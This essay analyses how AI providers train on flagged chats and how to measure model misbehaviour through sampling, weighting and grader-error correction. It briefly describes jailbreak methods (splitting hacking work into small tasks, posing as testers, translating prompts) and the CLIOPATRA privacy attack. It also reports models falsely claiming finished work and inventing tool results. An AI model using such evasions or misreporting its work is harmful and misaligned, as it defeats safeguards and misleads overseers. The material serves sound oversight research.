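Training the chat model and the classifier on the same flagged conversations can also make them fail on the same attacks. If each failed on 10% of attacks, 1% would get past both if their failures were independent, but 10% would if the same attacks defeated both.

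### Tests that come from the same pool

A developer might check whether training fixed the misbehavior by running the new model on the flagged cases. If the model was trained on those cases, a good score may only mean that it has learned them in particular. Anthropic says it tests each model against fixed sets of questions and may use the same training material at more than one stage. It doesn't explain in its notice whether it keeps test conversations out of training.

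The developer usually sets aside some cases before training and uses them only for testing. Choosing these cases at random isn't enough if one user appears many times. Suppose 20 of the 50 flagged cases come from someone who kept sending variations of one prompt, and the other 30 come from 30 different people. A random test set of 10 would contain about four of the variations, while about 16 would be in the training data. If the trained model resists all four and three of the other six, it scores 70%. Splitting the cases by user would put all 20 variations in either the training data or the test set. If they were in the training data and the test set had 10 other people's cases, a model that resists half the attacks from people it hasn't trained on would score 50%.

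A developer can also split the data by date, training on conversations up to the end of June and testing on those from July, to check how well the training carries over to tactics that people may have invented since. People active in both periods would still appear on both sides of the split, so the developer should remove them from one.

Privacy measures can make it harder to split conversations by user. Anthropic, for example, separates flagged content from the user's ID before training on it. A provider could split the conversations before removing the IDs, or replace each ID with a random code. The code would let the provider group one person's chats without seeing the name on the account, though it would protect the user less than removing the link entirely. Neither method would connect several accounts used by the same person.

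Even a test set kept completely separate from the training data measures only how the model handles the kinds of cases that get flagged. In the example, the trained model now resists 80% of the repeated requests that used to succeed and none of the disguised ones. Repeated requests made up 45 of the 50 flagged cases, so the model would score about 72% on a held-out set with the same mix, but only 24% on all 200 cases.

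### Does safety training carry over?

The example assumes that training on repeated requests has no effect on how the model responds to disguised ones. Real training often carries over to situations beyond its examples; otherwise, a model could refuse only requests it had already seen. But research suggests it carries over unevenly.

The hackers Anthropic caught in 2025 got past Claude's training by splitting their attack into small tasks and posing as security testers. Claude had evidently learned to refuse some requests for help with hacking, but not to refuse the same work when it was divided up.

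Comparing languages is another test, because developers tend to have more safety examples in English. In the 2023 experiment, translating unsafe prompts got far more of them past one model's safeguards, but the 2026 study of 61 model configurations found a less consistent gap between English and other languages. Some developers may have closed the gap by adding examples in other languages, so the later result doesn't necessarily show that English examples had become more effective.

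Improvement in one kind of conduct also doesn't guarantee improvement in another. According to OpenAI's replay study, the rate at which ChatGPT helped with violent wrongdoing fell by more than a third between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, while the rate at which it misstated or invented tool results tripled. OpenAI changed many things between the two models, so this doesn't prove that safety training caused either change.

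None of these studies trained a model on flagged conversations and then looked for the same fault in unflagged ones. Their results make it unsafe to assume that a fault has disappeared everywhere because it no longer appears in the archive, but they don't show how much of it would typically remain elsewhere.

### Opted-out users at their worst

An exception for flagged conversations also changes who appears in the training data. Suppose opted-out users account for 300,000 of 1,000,000 conversations and behave exactly like everyone else. Each group breaks the rules in 0.15% of its conversations. The classifier flags 1% of each group's conversations, and 12% of the flagged conversations actually break the rules. The provider may train on all 700,000 conversations from the other users, but only on the 3,000 flagged ones from the opted-out group.

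| | Users who allow training | Opted-out users |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 700,000 | 300,000 |
| Available for training | 700,000 | 3,000 |
| Violations among those available | 1,050 | 360 |
| Violation rate in the training data | 0.15% | 12% |

In the training data, opted-out users seem to break the rules 80 times as often as everyone else, because most of what they do with the chatbot, such as asking for recipes or help with letters, is missing.

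A model trained on flagged conversations could learn to associate danger with groups in which many people opt out of training. It is unlikely to associate danger with opting out itself, because a chat's text doesn't normally reveal the user's privacy settings. For example, suppose security researchers have 10,000 conversations, 90% of them from people who have opted out, and the classifier flags 3% of conversations whether or not the user has opted out. The training data would include all 1,000 conversations from researchers who allow training, 30 of them flagged, and 270 flagged conversations from those who opted out. Flagged conversations would make up about 24% of the researchers' conversations in the data, eight times their real share. A classifier trained on this data might become more suspicious of security questions in general.

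Careful labeling reduces the danger that a classifier trained on flagged conversations will repeat its mistakes. If reviewers mark the false flags as harmless, the classifier learns from each one that an ordinary security question can look alarming. If the provider uses the flag itself as the label, it trains the classifier to flag similar questions again.

The developer also learns very little about how its model fails opted-out users. If false reports of finished work are equally common in both groups, opted-out users receive 540 of the 1,800 false reports. Only three of those 540 are in the training data, because the classifier flags so few. Leaving out the flagged chats would remove the distorted picture of opted-out users, but it would also remove them from the training data entirely.

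### Could abusers protect their methods by ticking a box?

The main defense of the exception is that people who misuse chatbots have good reason to opt out. Without the exception, someone who found a new way to make a chatbot write ransomware could opt out and keep using the method, knowing the provider couldn't train against it.

In the running example, the classifier catches 25 requests disguised as fiction. If 20 of them come from users who have opted out, a provider without an exception would have only five examples to train on. An exception would add the other 20, which could improve the classifier noticeably. It would not help with the 225 disguised requests that were never flagged.

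The argument also doesn't support training on flagged chats, because a provider has to keep a chat and let someone read it to stop an abuser, but doesn't have to train on it. Under OpenAI's access rules, for instance, an investigator can discover a new method of abuse and ban the account even if the user's opt-out keeps the chat out of the training data.

Training a classifier is easier to justify, since its purpose is to recognize an attack method when other people try it. The same reasoning applies to training the chat model to refuse the attack, which is often a better defense than catching it afterward. But the provider may not need the user's own words for that, because a red team can write its own versions once investigators understand the method. These may miss details of the original, but they can cover many more variations and don't contain anyone's private conversations.

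The argument doesn't support training the chat model on flagged conversations for general improvement. Mara's pages of plot contain no method that anyone needs to defend against. Most flagged conversations in the running example break no rule, and once a reviewer has cleared one, the provider can no longer cite abusers as a reason to train the chat model on it.

Of the three companies, Google seems to come closest to the limit this argument supports, since its promise to users who have switched off saving appears to allow only updates to safety classifiers. The purpose given on Anthropic's help page is similarly narrow, but its privacy policy and consumer terms allow broader uses. Anthropic could keep most of the protection by limiting the exception in those documents to classifiers and to training Claude against confirmed attacks.

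## How can the distortion be measured and corrected?

The engineer looking for false reports of finished work could find out how common they are by reading a random sample of the conversations that no classifier flagged, even if she left most of them unread. If she picked the ones that looked interesting, she would replace the classifier's selection with her own.

### Reading what nobody flagged

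In the running example, 990,000 of the 1,000,000 conversations have no flag, and the model misbehaves in 1,940 of them. Suppose the provider draws 10,000 of the 990,000 at random and has people read these along with all 10,000 flagged ones. The random sample will contain about 20 cases of misbehavior. Because the provider drew one conversation in 99, each of these cases stands for 99. The 60 flagged cases stand only for themselves, since reviewers read every flagged conversation. The estimate is therefore

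60 × 1 + 20 × 99 = 2,040

which is close to the true figure of 2,000.

The statisticians Horvitz and Thompson published the general rule in 1952. Let π be the chance that a conversation had of being selected. Each case the reviewers find then counts 1/π times:

estimated total = sum of 1/π over all cases found

Here π is 1 for flagged conversations and 1/99 for the others. The estimate is right on average, however uneven the chances are, if reviewers judge correctly and every conversation had some chance of selection. Weighting cannot correct for conversations that had no chance of selection, such as those a provider deleted before the draw or never stored.

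The estimate still depends on chance, because the sample might contain 12 cases or 28 instead of 20. If the provider repeated the draw many times, about 95% of its estimates would fall between roughly 1,150 and 2,850. It would have to read four times as many unflagged conversations to halve that range. But even this rough estimate shows that flags catch only about 3% of misbehavior, which nobody could have learned from the archive.

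The same sample is much less useful for cases in which the model gives in to pressure to help with something harmful. Only 150 of these have no flag, so the sample will contain one or two on average. The true total is 200, but the provider will estimate 50 if the sample contains none and 347 if it contains three.

A sample can contain no cases of a behavior even when the behavior occurs. If it occurred in 0.03% of unflagged conversations, a sample of 10,000 would contain three cases on average but would have about a 5% chance of containing none. A provider that finds none can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below 0.03%, which still allows up to about 300 cases among the 990,000.

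The provider can improve its estimate for giving in by reading more of the conversations that scored just below the classifier's threshold. Suppose 135 of the 150 missed cases are among the 50,000 unflagged conversations with the highest scores. The provider could draw 5,000 conversations from that group, each with a weight of 10, and 5,000 from the other 940,000, each with a weight of 188. The total amount of reading would stay the same, but the typical error in the estimate for giving in would fall by almost half. The typical error for false reports would grow by about a third, because most of them have low scores and each one found there would count 188 times. The provider therefore has to decide which fault matters more before it draws the sample.

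### When the grader makes mistakes

At five minutes each, people would need more than 1,600 hours to read 20,000 conversations, so a developer will usually want an AI model to grade most of them. The grader will miss some misbehavior and wrongly mark some good conduct. Statisticians call the grader's recall its sensitivity. Its false-positive rate is the share of good conversations it marks by mistake. The share of conversations it marks in total, the apparent rate, is then

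apparent rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Rogan and Gladen worked out in 1978 how to get from the apparent rate back to the true one:

true rate = (apparent rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies this formula to AI graders and estimates the two error rates from examples with known correct answers.

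Suppose a grader catches 90% of misbehavior and wrongly marks only 0.5% of good conversations. If the model misbehaves in 0.2% of all conversations, the grader will mark 0.679%, more than three times the true rate. The formula corrects this:

(0.679% − 0.5%) ÷ (90% − 0.5%) = 0.2%

As with the classifier's flags, most of the marks are false, about 499 of every 679, because misbehavior is so rare.

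The correction works only if the provider knows the false-positive rate very precisely. Assuming a false-positive rate of 0.4% would give a true rate of 0.31%, while assuming 0.6% would give 0.09%. Assuming 0.7% would give a negative result, which *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) describes as an important limitation of the method. A provider could easily be this far off. If the grader wrongly marked five of 1,000 good conversations in a test, its real false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.2%.

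Published error rates are often much higher than in this example. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. In a test on 164 pairs, the model recognized 61 of the 70 similar ones but wrongly matched three of the 94 others, a false-positive rate of 3.2%. The study set the corrected estimate to zero whenever the apparent rate fell below 3.2%. If a grader with these error rates looked for misbehavior that occurs in 0.2% of conversations, about 19 of every 20 conversations it flagged would contain no misbehavior.

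Reweighting cannot recover the true failure rate from a batch in which the grader found no failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle transactions, includes such a batch. The grader had caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns, so this result is very weak evidence that the batch contained no failures.

For rare behavior, it is better to have people check every conversation the grader marks. In the random sample of 10,000 unflagged conversations, the grader would mark about 68, of which 18 would be real cases. People can read 68 conversations in less than six hours and discard the false marks. The provider then only has to correct for the cases the grader missed. Dividing 18 by the grader's sensitivity of 90% gives an estimate of 20 real cases. People still have to find some cases without the grader's help to measure its sensitivity.

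### Studying conversations without reading them

Anthropic built Clio to let its researchers study a broad sample of chats without reading them. A model first answers questions about each conversation, such as what the user wants done. Clio groups conversations with similar answers, and another model writes a title and summary for each group. Clio then arranges thousands of groups into a hierarchy that staff can browse. Anthropic's 2024 paper *Clio* estimated that processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

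Anthropic tells the models to omit private details from both the individual answers and the group summaries. It also discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and has a model remove any summary that still contains private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw chats contained information that could identify a person, a small group or an organization. This fell to 1.5% after the first step, and the researchers found none in the group summaries. An AI model scored this test, though it had correctly judged 98% of 1,237 test examples.

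People who checked 200 of Clio's summaries found 96% of them correct. Most of the errors were in long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some of the user's requests. A summary of a long agent session could similarly omit the instruction that the agent ignored.

Because Clio can analyze a random sample, Anthropic could use it to look for gaps in its own safety classifiers. Besides the role-players they missed and the job applicants they wrongly flagged, the classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text and wrongly flagged people choosing profile pictures. Clio also revealed a network of automated accounts asking for search keywords, although none of their conversations broke the rules individually.

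Anthropic applies weaker privacy protections in safety investigations. It switches off the minimum group sizes and the final audit, and a small number of authorized staff can trace results back to individual accounts.

#### Why Clio's groups don't give rates

Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights. In a pilot it described in August 2026, researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. They received only summaries and counts.

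Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) advises against using the groups to measure how often a behavior occurs. If researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one in each, however small. The summaries can then make the problem sound worse, so that agreeing with a user becomes "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic's earlier accuracy figures covered only questions about a conversation's topic, not about how the model behaved.

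To measure rates, Anthropic recommends having a model sort conversations into fixed categories. Its researchers did something similar in their study of distortions of reality, and compared some of the model's ratings with a person's. As Anthropic says of the pilot, errors caused by a badly worded question are hard to catch when no one can read the conversations.

#### Attacks on the privacy protections

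Clio's protections seem to work in tests but come with no mathematical guarantee. *Urania* (2025) proposes an alternative based on differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can change the published result.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed that Clio's privacy layers can fail together. They ran their own copy of the system on invented medical chats mixed with real public ones. An attacker who could add conversations to the data and knew a person's age, gender and one symptom recovered that person's medical history in up to 65% of cases. The AI auditor missed major leaks. The attack succeeded less often as the total number of conversations increased.

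Anthropic acknowledged the risk. For the pilot, it gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the results, and the team could not. Anthropic considers planting conversations impractical because it publishes the sampling period only after a study ends. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not properly test this kind of attack, and that giving more outsiders access makes the attack more tempting.

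The experiment shows that the protections can fail in conditions that favor the attacker. It does not show that anyone has exposed a real Claude user. The danger also depends on whether the provider publishes the summaries, since an attacker has to see them. A provider that published only a misbehavior rate would reveal much less.

### How Meta and YouTube estimate what they miss

Social media companies have estimated such rates for years. At first they mainly reported how much content they removed, which has the same weakness as an archive of flags. When Facebook began publishing figures on hate speech, its systems had found only 23.6% of the removed posts before a user reported them. By 2021 that share was over 97%, but Facebook (2021) warned that this percentage "doesn't tell us what we are missing".

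Meta, Facebook's parent company, therefore also measures prevalence, the share of content views that show something against its rules. Facebook (2019) compared this to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air. To estimate prevalence, Meta samples views and has people label the content. Sometimes two people label the same item and a third settles any disagreement. Meta publishes a range, such as 0.18% to 0.20%. For very rare violations it gives only an upper limit, for the same reason that a sample with no cases can't establish a rate of zero.

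According to Meta's *Precision*, updated in December 2025, the company checks its enforcement by drawing a separate sample from content it has already acted against and estimating how much of that content broke the rules. This is equivalent to reading flagged conversations to measure a classifier's precision.

YouTube's equivalent is the violative view rate, which Google's *Transparency Report* puts at 0.63% to 0.72% in late 2017 and 0.08% to 0.09% in late 2024. Barnett (2021), in *YouTube’s Violative View Rate Methodology*, explains that YouTube sorts videos into four groups by classifier score, plus a fifth for videos without a score. YouTube samples thousands of views a day, more heavily from the risky groups, and people judge the videos. Barnett's example of the benefit is a poll of 200 people about a policy that most of the population opposes. Sampling more heavily from the small group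 that is evenly divided reduces the margin of error from 4.1 percentage points to 3.4.

Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found the method sound. But Google paid for his review, and he did not evaluate the classifier, the quality of the human judgments or the underlying data.

Pinterest replaces most of the human labeling with an AI model, and people check some of the model's labels. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company draws a new sample each day, using risk scores to choose more of the suspicious items. It then weights the results to account for each item's chance of selection. The enforcement classifiers affect which items it samples but not how it labels them, so a change in their thresholds doesn't distort the measured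 prevalence. Prevalence was only weakly related to the number of confirmed user reports, which is a reason not to rely on complaints to measure how common a problem is.

These examples are more useful for the statistical question than for the privacy one. Meta's prevalence figures exclude private conversations on Messenger and Instagram, and a chat with Claude or ChatGPT is much more like a private message than a public post.

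### What OpenAI says about its sample

OpenAI may already keep such a sample, since it says it may retain "a sample of requests" from customers who use the Decisions API under Private Retention. OpenAI also says, in the 23 November 2026 copy of its API documentation, that this API follows the same policy as its Responses API, so it may sample Responses API requests too.

The documentation doesn't specify the sample's size or the rule for drawing it. It also doesn't specify whether all unflagged requests can be chosen, what the software checks for, or whether OpenAI publishes any results. Because the documentation uses the word "may", OpenAI could also keep no sample. OpenAI refers readers to an appendix of its technical white paper for more on Private Retention.

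Even a random sample of requests would heavily overrepresent long tasks unless analysts gave them less weight. If OpenAI kept 1% of requests, an agent task of 500 requests would have a 99% chance of contributing at least one, while a task with a single request would have a 1% chance. A sampled request might also lack the context needed to judge it, such as the invoice agent's earlier deletions.

### What a random sample costs users

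About 9,980 of the 10,000 conversations in the random sample contain neither a violation nor any misbehavior. Users whose chats are flagged have at least written something that looked suspicious to a classifier, but these conversations were selected by chance. The sample could include a chat that Mara deleted after asking for a soup recipe.

Current safety exceptions mostly don't let providers keep or read chats without suspecting misuse, because companies wrote them to deal with suspected misuse. To get better evidence, a provider would need a wider exception that also covers some chats where it doesn't suspect anyone.

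A large provider can get good evidence with only a small risk that any one user's conversations are kept, because the margin of error depends almost entirely on how many conversations people read, not on what share of the total they are. If a smaller provider keeps one unflagged conversation in 99, a user with 100 of them has about a 64% chance of having at least one kept. A provider with 100 million conversations could estimate its rate about as precisely from the same number, 10,000, and the same user's chance would be only about 1%.

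They can also reduce what they keep. The table compares a long-lasting random sample with three less intrusive methods.

| Method | What the provider keeps | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample, kept for a year | Sampled conversations | Some customers and chats are outside the pool |
| Random sample, read within 30 days | Reviewers' verdicts | Nobody can look for a fault discovered later |
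| Automated grading before deletion | The grader's verdicts | The grader makes more mistakes on some kinds of chat than on others |
| Volunteers only | Volunteers' conversations | Volunteers differ from other users |

#### Short windows

A provider could draw the sample as conversations take place, have people read it within the ordinary retention window, and keep only their verdicts. Sampling should happen immediately because users may delete conversations, but the usual delay before erasure leaves some time for reading. The provider would need broader permission to read chats but would not need to store them for longer.

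It would not help the engineer who first noticed false reports in April. For her, the provider could keep a smaller random sample for a year. If it kept 2,000 conversations a month, it would have about 43 false reports by the end of the year, but only three or four from January. She could see what the early cases looked like but could not reliably tell whether the rate changed in February.

#### Automated grading before deletion

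Software could grade every conversation, which would avoid sampling error, and the provider could still delete the text on schedule. Much as with OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, no one at the company would read ordinary chats.

But grading more conversations doesn't make the grader more accurate. In the example above, it would mark 6,790 of the 1,000,000 conversations, and the provider would have to know its false-positive rate almost exactly to recover the true count of 2,000. Someone has to read conversations to measure that rate. If the provider used only volunteers' chats, the result might be wrong for everyone else. For example, a grader that rarely makes mistakes on homework questions might make many on security research. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* acknowledges a similar weakness in its correction, which assumes that the grader's error rates stay the same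 across all 65,704 pairs.

If the provider replaces the grader, it should run the old and new graders on the same conversations for a while, so that it can distinguish a change in the grader from a change in the model.

#### Volunteers

Researchers can avoid overriding anyone's choice by using only conversations from people who have agreed to that use. OpenAI did this in its replay study, as did Anthropic when it sampled Claude Code conversations for METR. But people who agree may use the model differently from people who don't. Suppose the model falsely reports finished work in 0.12% of the 700,000 conversations from users who allow training and in 0.32% of the 300,000 from users who don't. The rate across all conversations is 0.18%, but a study of only the first group will find about 0.12%, however many of their conversations it includes.

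People who volunteer their conversations for public collections can use models differently from ordinary users. *Clio* reports that *WildChat* contained many requests for help writing prompts for an image generator, and that *LMSYS-Chat-1M* contained more attempts to test a model's limits than ordinary Claude traffic did. Anthropic's outside partners tested their questions on *WildChat* because they could read its conversations. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories when applied to real Claude conversations.

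A provider can partly correct for this distortion by having software count the topics in all conversations and then giving more weight to topics that volunteers rarely discuss. This would fix a shortage of legal questions, for instance, but it would not help if people who opt out ask different kinds of legal questions from those who don't.

The best compromise for counting a fault the provider already knows about is probably to have people read a random sample of conversations within the ordinary retention period. This avoids the bias of relying on volunteers and requires no extra storage. Users would still have to accept that a stranger might read a conversation nobody had complained about, so the provider should say this plainly next to the opt-out setting.

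### What a published rate should state

If a developer says only that its model misbehaves in 0.2% of conversations, outsiders can't judge the claim. The table lists the information they would need, using the running example.

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Pool | All 1,000,000 consumer conversations begun in March, including those users later deleted |
| Sampling rule | All 10,000 flagged conversations and 10,000 of the other 990,000, drawn at random as they took place |
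| Classifier version | The version and threshold in use, with the date of any change during the month |
| Exclusions | Business customers with zero data retention (ZDR), with an estimate of how many conversations they had |
| Grader error | Sensitivity and false-positive rate, and the number of examples people labeled to measure them |

The developer should also define the misbehavior and publish the number of cases found in each part of the sample, neither of which would reveal what a user wrote. With the 60 flagged cases and the 20 unflagged ones, anyone could repeat the calculation and work out the margin of error.

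Pinterest's internal records come close to this standard. For each daily run, Dobi and colleagues store which items the system sampled, their weights, and the versions of the policy, instructions and AI model used to label them. When Pinterest changes the scores it uses for sampling, it checks that the old and new versions give similar rates. But it treats the rates for sensitive policies as confidential, so outsiders can't check them.

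OpenAI's replay study gives the rates and describes most of the pool of chats, but it is unclear whether the pool included flagged chats from users who allowed training. If OpenAI excluded them, the study could have underestimated how often ChatGPT helps with violent wrongdoing, because chats in which it does so are especially likely to be flagged. Stating the exclusions would have let readers judge how serious this problem is.
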